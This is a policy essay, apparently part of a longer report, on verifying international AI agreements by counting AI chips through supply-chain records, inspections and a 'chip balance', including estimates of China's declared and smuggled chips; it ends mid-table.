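# Undeclared AI chips under consent-based verification, and how far concentrated chip manufacture limits them

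## Declared sites, undeclared chips and how AI chips are made

An AI chip is a data-centre processor for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Developers of the largest models use thousands of these chips for months at a time. Chips are an obvious thing for an international agreement on AI to monitor because a large stock of them requires money, buildings and electricity, whereas anyone can copy code for free. Under such an agreement, each state would report its AI data centres (the declared sites) and open them to agreed checks. Inspectors could enter these sites and keep their equipment running there only with the host state's consent. Undeclared chips are AI chips that a state holds but has not reported, wherever they are. Consent-based checks are poorly suited to finding them, since no state will invite inspectors to a stockpile that it denies having.

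No agreement of this kind is in force. The United States and China have a new dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred word for AI. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would involve exchanging testing practices and setting up a channel for serious incidents, but did not mention counting chips. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

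Suppose a state declares eight data centres containing 400,000 AI chips. Inspectors from the other party visit all eight, count 400,000 chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe similar inspections in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The main purpose of those inspections is to ensure that declared chips stay in their data centres, and Scher and Thiergart think states could begin them immediately if they had access. But an exact count at the eight declared sites would not show whether the state has chips elsewhere, so the 400,000 might be all the chips it owns or half of them.

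Checking what declared chips do and ruling out a large undeclared stock are different tasks that need different evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides each task into two subgoals. For declared uses of computing, inspectors have to show that AI models and their outputs were produced as the operator claims (subgoal 1A), and that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require, for instance that a safety test really gave the reported result (1B). For undeclared uses, inspectors have to account for everything that known data centres do (2A), and show that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips that could do forbidden work (2B). The delegates in the invented case are asking about 2B.

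Baker and colleagues apply "declared" to uses of computing rather than to buildings, so a chip at a declared site can still do undeclared work. Detecting that work is technically hard. Inspectors can use power meters and logs to look for it, but only on servers they have found and can access.

The paper by Baker and colleagues proposes six layers of checking: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. According to the paper, each layer could verify compliance by itself if states built it in full. But the hardware layers can check a hidden chip only if somebody fitted the feature at the factory or has already found the chip. The paper lists possible unilateral use as an advantage only for national intelligence.

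Governments and firms also gain supplier knowledge, which is what they learn from making, selling and licensing chips, and they don't need the eventual holder's consent to get it. Scher and Thiergart advise prioritising tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centres. They argue that advances in distributed training will let many data centres act as one, so a cheating state could spread a large training run over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, and that covert sites may be hard to detect in any case. The chip supply chain is narrow, and they expect tracking chips to be more reliable, though they would still watch data centres.

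### From design to server

*How AI Chips Are Made*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides production into design, fabrication and packaging, after which manufacturers assemble the chips into accelerators and then into servers. How much outsiders can learn depends on who does each step.

The companies that design AI chips usually don't own the plants that make them. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip numbers from public data, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips and over 66% of the computing capacity. Google shipped the second most, mostly TPUs for its own data centres, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei had smaller shares. Huawei, with about 6% of the chips in 2025, uses a separate manufacturing chain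 because US export controls restrict its access to the plants that serve the others. Volumes have kept rising since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists about 800,000 TPUs from Broadcom, Google's supply partner, for the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. A designer knows how many chips it has ordered and sold, and who first bought them.

A fabrication plant prints a chip's circuits onto round silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies, the bare processors. Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. TSMC relies on a single Dutch firm, ASML, for the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, most AI chips come from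 versions of one TSMC process that probably only two or three plants support. TSMC can count the wafers it runs for each customer's design, but its total output is a poor guide to how many AI chips it makes. The four largest AI chip designers that use TSMC took only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, while phone processors and other products took much of the rest.

High-bandwidth memory and packaging are much better places to count AI chips from the outside, because nearly all of the supply goes into AI chips. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. An H100 board has room for six stacks, and the most common versions use five. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's supply. TSMC then joins the memory and processor into a single unit using CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and it essentially controls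 that capacity too, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together consumed over 90% of both memory and CoWoS supply by value in 2025. Epoch AI puts fabrication roughly 16 weeks before shipment and packaging roughly 8 weeks before, so TSMC has a record of a processor about four months before the designer ships it.

MIRI's draft would build on this by having inspectors install cameras, make spot checks and count components at successive stages of production, including discarded defective parts, to confirm that the numbers match. This would require consent from the authorities where the plants are, especially in Taiwan, rather than from the state that ends up with the chips. That advantage disappears when a state makes its chips domestically, and MIRI concedes that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

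The supply chain becomes less concentrated once the chips are packaged. Many firms, including Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro, build them into servers, which go to cloud companies, resellers and other buyers. Boards and servers carry serial numbers, so from this point a seller can match each unit to a delivery address. However, the buyer may not be the user. Most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they train and run models on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

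Very little of this is public. Nvidia tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from "large cloud providers" or "hyperscalers" as a group, and Epoch AI has to infer which companies that includes. Estimating the number of chips takes more guesswork. Nvidia's revenue from computing products between February and October 2025 was $111.0 billion, by Epoch AI's tabulation, and Epoch AI converts this to a number of chips using estimated prices and an assumed mix of models. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, although estimates for Nvidia's two recent chip generations are more precise because Nvidia has disclosed their total shipments.

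A government with access to the firms' order books should do better than that, though it is hard to judge from outside by how much. Licensing gives it more information. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Officials now learn of those shipments before they leave. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, so the licence records presumably omit the American cloud firms' own purchases.

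### Adding up different chips

Chip counts need a common unit because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI converts other chips to this unit by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so the 400,000 chips in the invented case would be 400,000 H100-equivalents if they were H100s and 920,000 if they were TPUv7s. Inspectors who counted chips without checking the model could misjudge their computing capacity by more than half.

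H100-equivalents compare chips by their specifications on paper, but real performance also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI's index of capacity for running AI agents takes these into account. By that measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in operations per second grew 2.6-fold. A hidden stock of recent chips may therefore be more useful to its owner than its size in H100-equivalents suggests.

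In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the capacity of all AI chips sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and the capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. MIRI's author guesses that the institute's proposed agreement would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but says that nobody knows. The top of that range is about 3% of the January total. It is also more than the invented state's total declared capacity, if its chips are H100s.

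### Source, quantity and location

Suppliers' records are much more useful for some questions about chips than for others. A chip's origin is easy to establish, since nearly every leading-edge AI chip is made at TSMC. But this concentration has not given anyone control over who gets the chips. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that TSMC helped produce over three million advanced dies for Chinese firms' AI efforts, sometimes in violation of US rules.

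Estimating how many chips exist is harder, as an episode from late 2024 shows. Epoch AI estimates the world's supply of memory and subtracts what the four big chip designers used. In the last quarter of that year, the unexplained remainder rose to about 38% of supply, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory ahead of US export controls. But the remainder also includes memory used by designers that Epoch AI does not track, idle capacity and modelling error, and Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones. An outsider with only these figures could have told that a lot of memory had gone somewhere unusual, but not how much of it was in Chinese hands.

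The hardest question is where the chips are now, because the makers' involvement ends at the sale. From customs records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI calculates that 72% of the AI computing capacity produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Smuggling makes these shares less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. The estimate covers only hardware that physically crossed the border, not chips in other countries that Chinese customers use through the cloud. The median is higher than the top of MIRI's guess for what its agreement would miss, but the two figures measure different things, because a state could choose to declare smuggled chips and inspectors could find others.

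An agreement between states can work with a fairly rough idea of where chips are. If the delegates in the invented case know how many chips are in the country, they can subtract the declared ones to estimate how many are undeclared, without knowing the address of a ninth site. Any error in the country total causes an equal error in that estimate, so smuggling matters more here than its share of the world's chips would suggest.

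People disagree about whether supplier knowledge makes a consent-based regime more credible. Some argue that estimates from supplier records are irrelevant if a state refuses access. Others accept that the estimates limit how many chips a state could hide, but they expect that limit to loosen as more countries make their own chips, so they want agreements soon. The value of the estimates depends largely on how precise the records are. If the invented state declares 400,000 chips and the records put its holdings between 410,000 and 450,000, it has at most 50,000 hidden chips, and the delegates can work this out without its permission. If the records only narrow the total to between 400,000 and 900,000, the delegates cannot tell an honest declaration of 400,000 from one that omits half a million chips.

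## The view that consent decides everything and there was never a window

People who want an AI agreement soon often argue that verification will get harder. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present MIRI's draft agreement and warn that delay makes several obstacles to robust monitoring more likely, including a less concentrated chip supply chain.

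A sceptic would say that inspectors can work only where the host lets them in, so whether the host agrees or refuses, it doesn't matter who made the chips. On this view, nobody needs to hurry to sign an agreement before China can make its own advanced chips, because foreign manufacture never helped with verification.

None of the main studies of AI verification seems to draw that conclusion, so the argument below is a reconstruction from premises they mostly support.

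1. To verify what a state does with its AI chips, inspectors have to count chips on site, install monitors or re-run samples of the work. All of these need the host's permission.
2. A supplier can refuse to sell a state more chips. Refusing does not let the supplier into any building or show what the chips already inside are doing.
3. If a state admits inspectors, they can verify its chips whoever made them. A camera works as well in a hall of Huawei chips as in a hall of Nvidia chips.
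4. If a state refuses, nobody can verify its chips, even if it bought every one of them abroad.
5. So whether anyone can verify a state's compliance depends on its consent and not on where its chips come from. The end of concentrated chip manufacture would close no window.

### Refusing to sell and getting in

US export policy bears out the second premise. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule restricted access to American chips and that President Trump scrapped it in May 2025. Trump then relaxed controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, and put a 25% tariff on them. These changes affected who could buy American chips, but they gave no American official the right to enter a Chinese data centre. Smugglers also get round the controls, and Chatham House notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek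 built a competitive model despite limits on its computing power.

A seller can attach conditions to a sale, though. The Chip Security Act, which was before Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme already checks some defence exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests adapting the programme to AI hardware.

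A buyer who accepts such terms has consented, but presumably because it wanted chips that it could not easily get elsewhere. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses the same incentive, since members could buy AI chips from each other with a presumption of approval, while non-members would face a presumption of denial. A state with advanced plants of its own would gain less from joining. So even if consent decided everything, concentrated manufacture could still matter because it could help to obtain that consent.

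The strength of this bargaining power is hard to judge. A government that thinks its survival depends on secret AI work won't give up that work for a supply of chips, and it may be able to get the chips anyway through smuggling. Export controls may help more by keeping large stocks of chips out of some countries. Scher and Thiergart point out that this reduces the number of governments that need to take part in a verification regime.

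### What each method needs from the host

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by the permission they require. Five are "national technical means", an arms-control term for methods a state can use on its own: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip plants and AI developers, which require permission for access. The remaining two, location tracking and automatic reporting by the chips, require an agreement that covers the main hardware manufacturers.

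Half of the methods therefore work without the suspected state's permission. But they are mostly ways to find data centres and hardware, whereas the first premise is about checking what known chips do. The table below applies the same test to a longer list.

| Method | Permission it needs | Can outsiders use it unilaterally? |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | The host's | No |
| On-chip features | The chipmaker's government for new chips; the host's for refitting old ones | Partly, on exported chips |
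| Network taps | The host's | No |
| Power meters and other sensors on site | The host's | No |
| Electricity records | The utility's | Only by espionage |
| Satellite images | None | Yes |
| Aircraft and drones | Access to the host's airspace | Only covertly |
| Whistleblowers | None, but the host can obstruct them | Yes |
| Interviews | The host's, for people on its territory | Rarely |
| National intelligence | None | Yes |
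| Customs, sales and financial records | That of whoever holds the records | Yes, for records kept outside the host state |

Site inspection is the verification method that most clearly depends on consent. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. MIRI's *Summary* of their work adds that inspections would require a tighter and more detailed agreement, so a regime that begins early needs more consent than one that waits for better hardware.

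A host can also grant partial access. Under the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors outside former missile plants could weigh departing vehicles, and sometimes x-ray them, but could not go in. Scher and colleagues think similar monitoring from outside a data centre would give some clues through its power draw, heat and network traffic. To be reasonably sure no forbidden work was happening, they would probably want inspectors, cameras or special chip features inside.

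Network taps and sensors require more cooperation from the host than cameras do. The verifier compares what they record with the host's declared work. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier also re-runs some of that work on a separate cluster that both sides trust. The host must let the devices in, leave them alone, and provide the code and data for the re-run.

Harack, Trager and colleagues propose such a scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that it could verify rules on data-centre computing after a few years of serious effort, though not today. They think unilateral methods are of limited use for learning what a state computes, but can show in broad terms what it invests in computing and power.

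The argument from consent is weaker for on-chip features. Several servers can confirm a chip's rough location by sending it signals and timing its replies, because the delay indicates its approximate distance from each one. MIRI notes that regulators could require chipmakers to build this in, which would remove the need for continuing access to data centres. The permission that matters would then come from the chipmaker's government, before the sale.

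The chip identifies itself with a private key, so an owner who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough to stop a capable state from doing this, and that better ones are at least two years away. Refitting chips already in use requires temporary physical access, and therefore the host's consent. A state that makes its own chips could leave out the location feature or build in a secret way to bypass it. So the third premise holds for counting chips, but who made them affects how far inspectors can trust what the chips report.

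Satellites can be used to look for undeclared chips without a state's consent, but small sites are hard to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. The equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites. The study's image classifier found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it.

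These estimates also assume that nobody is hiding the site. If a state conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think outsiders can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues, however, expect sites with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, although they don't say how much concealment they assume. To hide a site, a state could build underground or pump its waste heat into a lake. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers data centres in the sea, and notes that nobody yet knows whether they are feasible at the scale of frontier training.

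Suppose the state with eight declared data centres has hidden another 50,000 chips. In one building, the chips would draw tens of megawatts, and satellites would have a fair chance of spotting the building. Spread over ten sites of 5,000 chips each, they would draw about 6 megawatts per site, which Scher and Thiergart think is probably too little to reveal a site.

Whistleblowers don't need their government's permission either, but the government can stop them from reaching anyone. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews with employees as a remedy, but those do need permission. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes incentives such as asylum for informants and their families, and payments like those of the US securities regulator, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.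 He also suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but few researchers seem likely to reveal a state project with an official of that state in the room.

A state can gather intelligence on another without its consent, but consent can make this easier. Scher notes that arms-control treaties from SALT I to New START authorised national technical means and barred the parties from interfering with them. Scher and colleagues copy these terms into their draft, along with a ban on deliberate concealment. The ban gives other parties grounds for complaint if they catch a state hiding chips, but does little to help them catch it. Baker and colleagues add that third parties find it hard to check an intelligence service's claims.

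### How much consent the studies expect

The studies accept that access is hard to get. Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and say that even then verification would need some participation from the monitored countries. Baker and colleagues think that a severe shock could bring rivals to cooperate quickly, and cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as a precedent. Wasil and colleagues say that a state's willingness depends on how much it distrusts other states and fears AI, and warn that inspections may rely on the permission of the states under suspicion. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

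The history of arms control partly supports the sceptic. Soviet objections to on-site inspection were an obstacle to Cold War agreements, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had existed for thirteen years before states agreed on its model rules for inspections. But consent also depends on what inspectors ask for. Harack and colleagues observe that new ways of verifying missiles widened the political options late in the Cold War and helped make the INF Treaty possible.

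### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected undeclared site at another party's request. The model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member call for a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state and gives the host no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever requested such an inspection.

Scher and colleagues adapt the procedure for AI:

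1. A party requests an inspection on the basis of credible information about dangerous AI activities.
2. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, considers the evidence. It may ask for more information, and it can approve an inspection only by consensus.
3. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the Council's call. Meanwhile other parties may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave it.
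4. The visiting team consists of inspectors whom both the host and the requesting party have approved. They report only what bears on the agreement.

The consensus rule makes this inspection provision weaker than its chemical-weapons model for the two countries that matter most, because China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own sites. Even after a vote in favour, the host could refuse to let inspectors in, though refusal might look like an admission of guilt. The draft also provides for sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. These don't need the target's consent, but they respond to a violation that somebody already has evidence of.

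Inspectors also need to know where to look before a challenge inspection. The draft allows at most 20 a year on any party's territory unless the Council changes the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are between roughly 1,300 and 30,000 data centres above 1 megawatt worldwide. At 20 inspections a year, visiting a thousand buildings in one party's territory would take fifty years.

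*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests looking for leads in purchases of data-centre equipment. It also recommends searching declared data centres for chips in secret rooms or in areas that supposedly contain none, because a host that admits inspectors may not show them everything.

### Where the argument fails

The argument from consent works for declared sites. The host can withhold everything that inspectors need inside the building. If it cooperates, they can count its chips and meter its power whether the chips were made in Taiwan or at a domestic plant. The claim that an agreement covering only declared data centres must come before chip manufacture spreads therefore has to rest on bargaining power or on-chip features, and neither looks strong enough to support it.

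A state that cheats is likely to admit inspectors to some sites and keep them out of others, but the third and fourth premises treat each state as doing only one or the other. The invented state could welcome inspectors into its eight declared data centres and say nothing about a ninth. Under the third premise it would count as verified, even though its consent covered only the sites on its own list. Scher and colleagues, who want states to gather their chips into monitored facilities, acknowledge this problem. They worry that a state could deliberately undermine that effort at home while running a secret project.

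Koopmanschap and Barten find the same gap in eight proposals for AI agreements, which concentrate on stopping the misuse of monitored chips and pay less attention to tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They argue that if nobody can find hidden facilities, a regime monitors only the computing power that states choose to show.

A defender could tighten the third premise so that "admits inspectors" means admitting them anywhere at any time. Few states would agree to that, and inspectors would still have to know where to go. An honest state could open every building anyone named and still be unable to prove that no others held undeclared chips.

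The defender could instead use the fourth premise to argue that discovering a hidden stock is not verification, since nobody can see what the chips are doing. This is fair if the agreement only restricts how states use chips. But the draft by Scher and colleagues also prohibits any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under such a rule, 50,000 undeclared chips in hidden data centres are a violation whatever they compute. The delegates might find grounds to suspect a violation from manufacturing and sales records, without entering the country.

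Sharing those records also requires consent. For chips made in Taiwan, the Taiwanese authorities and TSMC can give it, but for chips made at home it has to come from the government under suspicion and its own firms. Wasil and colleagues list local manufacture as a way to evade customs monitoring. The place of manufacture therefore determines whose permission the delegates need for undeclared chips, so the argument's conclusion that a chip's origin makes no difference does not follow.

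## The view that concentrated manufacture limits undeclared chips

A state can hide only chips that somebody has made, and every chip it holds came from a domestic maker, a lawful seller or a smuggler. If outsiders can count the chips arriving by each route, they can estimate the state's total. The delegates in the invented case subtract the declared chips from that total. If few chips remain, any ninth site must be small.

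### Counting chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart's supply-chain argument for this approach starts with the small number of chip plants to watch. Fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips, whereas the world has tens of thousands of data centres, of which probably only a small fraction contain AI chips.

A state could try to build a chip plant in secret. For the most advanced chips, it would need ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking such equipment would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years, depending on how much of the supply chain the monitors cover and whether another way of making the chips becomes viable. They worry more about an alternative method if states have very capable AI systems to help find one.

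Counting chips where they are made also works when a state disperses them to avoid detection by satellite. Spreading 50,000 chips over ten small sites makes each site harder to spot, but it doesn't change how many chips the state has acquired. Scher and Thiergart want governments to treat AI chips about as seriously as nuclear material, but outsiders who lose track of chips will struggle to find them again, because a chip has no distinctive physical signature and looks much like any other computer from a distance.

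The full scheme requires a lot of consent because inspectors would monitor the plants as well as the data centres. A chip balance is cruder, but it uses records that makers and sellers mostly keep already, so a government with access to those records could start calculating it before anyone signs an agreement.

### The chip balance

Take one state and a date on which accounting begins. On that date the state holds some chips, its opening stock. Afterwards it can gain chips by making them, importing them lawfully or obtaining them through diversion, and it can lose them by exporting or retiring them. At any later date, therefore:

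chips held = opening stock + domestic output + lawful imports + diverted imports − exports − retirements

Every chip that the state holds is either declared or undeclared, so subtracting the declared chips gives the balance:

undeclared chips = opening stock + domestic output + lawful imports + diverted imports − exports − retirements − declared chips

Suppose the invented state began with 150,000 chips. Since then it has made 40,000, imported 260,000 lawfully and obtained 20,000 through smugglers. It has exported 5,000 and scrapped 15,000. It therefore holds 450,000. If it declares 400,000, then 50,000 are undeclared.

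The equation is exact, but outsiders have only estimates to put into it. To find the most chips that could be undeclared, the delegates would use the highest plausible figure for each term that adds chips and the lowest plausible figure for each that subtracts them.

| Term | Who can estimate it without the holder's consent | How well |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Designers and sellers, from past sales | Well for recent lawful sales, poorly for smuggled chips |
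| Domestic output | Foreign suppliers of memory and equipment, in part | Moderately, while the state's firms publish their sales |
| Lawful imports | Designers, sellers and licensing officials | Well |
| Diverted imports | Investigators, from the cases they discover | Poorly |
| Exports | Customs officials and buyers in other countries | Moderately |
| Retirements | Nobody | Hardly at all |
| Declared chips | Nobody; inspectors count them with consent | Almost exactly, once they have access |

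The state's consent matters mainly for the terms at the bottom of the table, which the state wants to prove because each export, retirement or declared chip lowers the number of chips it might be hiding. If it claims that 30,000 chips burned out, the delegates can refuse to subtract them until inspectors have seen the wreckage. The state gains nothing by keeping the inspectors out, because the 30,000 chips stay in its balance. It has the opposite incentive for the terms that add chips, and of these, domestic output is the easiest to conceal.

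Retirements need a rule like this because outsiders can only guess how many chips have been retired. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, makes no allowance for chips that have burned out. Epoch AI had to guess even for CoreWeave, a publicly traded American cloud company that publishes much about its fleet. Epoch assumed that CoreWeave retired about half of its 17,000 processors from 2022 during the following year.

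Lawful imports are easier to estimate because Nvidia designed several chips for China, so outsiders can attribute nearly all sales of those models to Chinese customers. For the H800 and A800, Epoch AI starts from China's 19% share of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the relevant period. For the later H20, it uses Nvidia's reported revenue. One customer outside China bought about $500 million of H20s, but Epoch AI considers the effect on its estimates negligible.

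Customs data are a weaker substitute for sellers' records. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, adds US chip production to reported US chip imports, and the total covers only half of the chips the country consumes. Many of the missing chips presumably enter inside phones, servers and other finished products. AI chips also usually cross borders inside servers, so the delegates would have to follow servers as well as chips.

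Verifiers should also keep a separate balance for each chip model, because in a single count of chips, a surplus of weak chips could hide a shortage of strong ones. According to ChinaTalk, China lawfully bought almost 1.5 million H20s, but their combined capacity was only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. Totals of computing power can also mislead if they don't specify the precision of the operations. A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1,590,000 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100s if the speech meant 16-bit operations, but about 800,000 if it meant 8-bit ones.

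The balance covers chips inside one state. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers can also use about 1 million H100-equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) in other countries through the cloud. Those chips belong in the balances of the countries that host them, and may go uncounted if a host country has not joined the agreement.

### A balance for China at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) allows a rough comparison between China's smuggled chips and those it bought lawfully or made itself. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI describes as roughly a quarter of China's lawful and domestic supply. That implies a lawful and domestic supply of about 1.2 million. The median estimate of smuggling is higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents or roughly a third of China's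 total, which implies a total of about 2 million, including about 1.3 million lawful or domestic chips.

Other figures fit reasonably well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the computing capacity of leading AI chips at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. With a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, that is a little over 1 million. ChinaTalk counts about 1.36 million, made up of 460,000 from lawful imports, about 700,000 from Huawei, and about 200,000 from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and smaller Chinese designers. Most of the difference is probably because Epoch AI includes only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips in its Chinese category. Without the chips from the other Chinese designers, ChinaTalk's total is about 1.16 million.

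Suppose China declares 1.2 million H100-equivalents, covering all its lawfully acquired and domestically made chips but none of the smuggled ones. If we assume no chips were exported or retired, the undeclared chips are exactly those smuggled chips.

| Estimate of smuggling | Diverted chips (H100-equivalents) | Total held | Undeclared share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 90% interval | 290,000 | 1.49 million | 19% |
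| Median | 660,000 | 1.86 million | 35% |
| High end of the 90% interval | 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

The delegates would have good reason to reject this declaration, because even the low estimate leaves 290,000 H100-equivalents unexplained. But they could not tell whether undeclared chips made up a fifth of China's total or more than half.

A more careful cheat would declare 1.49 million chips, including just enough smuggled ones to match the low estimate. The undeclared remainder could then be anywhere from zero to 1.3 million, and the declaration would look the same as an honest one.

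The table also treats the 1.2 million as exact. If ChinaTalk is right about the smaller Chinese designers, the remainder at the median is about 820,000 rather than 660,000. The balance gives an upper limit only if it includes every maker, and this omission is larger than many of the hidden stocks that parties to an agreement might worry about.

Sellers' records also set an upper limit on the number of smuggled chips, without relying on evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI attributes about 60% of Nvidia's computing capacity to the five largest American cloud companies and smaller shares to xAI, CoreWeave and lawful Chinese buyers, leaving roughly a quarter with other owners. Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so that quarter comes to about 3 million. If the large buyers kept their chips, as Epoch AI assumes, smugglers cannot have taken more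 Nvidia chips than that. The estimate is rough, and the true figure must be well below 3 million because cloud companies outside China hold many of the remaining chips. Checks on those companies would lower the limit.

Such a calculation also has to allow for undelivered chips. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Nvidia probably meant them for Chinese customers once exports were approved. An outsider who compared production with known owners but left out this stock would count 700,000 chips as missing, more than the median estimate for everything smuggled into China.

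ChinaTalk estimates the capacity available to China at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and cloud access abroad. A companion article independently reached almost the same number by working backwards from the needs of Chinese AI models. Even so, ChinaTalk says it is confident in its estimate only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because of smuggling and remote access.

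### The smallest hidden stock that accounting can detect

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with plutonium and enriched uranium. They compare the amount of material that should be in a plant with the amount they measure there, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". This difference is rarely zero, even when no material has been diverted, because no measurement is perfect. So inspectors need to know how large it must be before measurement error becomes an unlikely explanation.

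The same calculation works for chips, assuming the error in a state's balance follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a known standard deviation (a measure of the error's typical size).

1. The delegates choose how often they are willing to accuse an honest state. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, they raise the alarm when the remainder exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, because a bell curve has 5% of its area above that point.
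2. A hidden stock shifts the whole curve upwards by the size of the stock.
3. To catch the cheat 95% of the time, 95% of the shifted curve must lie above the alarm level. Its centre must therefore be another 1.645 standard deviations higher.
4. The smallest stock that they can detect this reliably is the sum of the two distances, about 3.3 standard deviations.

If the standard deviation were 60,000 chips, a number invented for illustration, the delegates would raise the alarm at a remainder of about 99,000. They could reliably detect a hidden stock of about 200,000. A stock of 99,000 would set off the alarm half the time, and the 50,000 chips in the invented case would do so about one time in five.

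The delegates could lower the threshold by tolerating more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the smallest stock they could detect with 95% probability falls to about 150,000. But they would wrongly suspect one honest state in five, and an agreement seems unlikely to survive that for long.

Slow cheating is harder to catch than fast cheating. Suppose each year's accounts have an independent error of 60,000 chips, and a state that diverts 200,000 chips in one year has a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. If the state instead diverts 50,000 a year for four years, it ends up with the same stock. Over those four years, the accumulated error only doubles, to 120,000, because independent errors partly cancel, but that is enough to cut the chance that the four-year total sets off the alarm to about half.

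Epoch AI reports the 5th and 95th percentiles of its models as confidence intervals. On a bell curve those two points are 3.3 standard deviations apart, the same distance as in the rule, so the smallest hidden stock that accounting can reliably detect is about equal to the width of the 90% interval. The table below applies this to the Chinese balance, using ChinaTalk's intervals for lawful imports and domestic output and Epoch AI's for diversion.

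| Source of error | 90% interval (H100-equivalents) | Smallest stock detectable if this were the only error |
|---|---|---|
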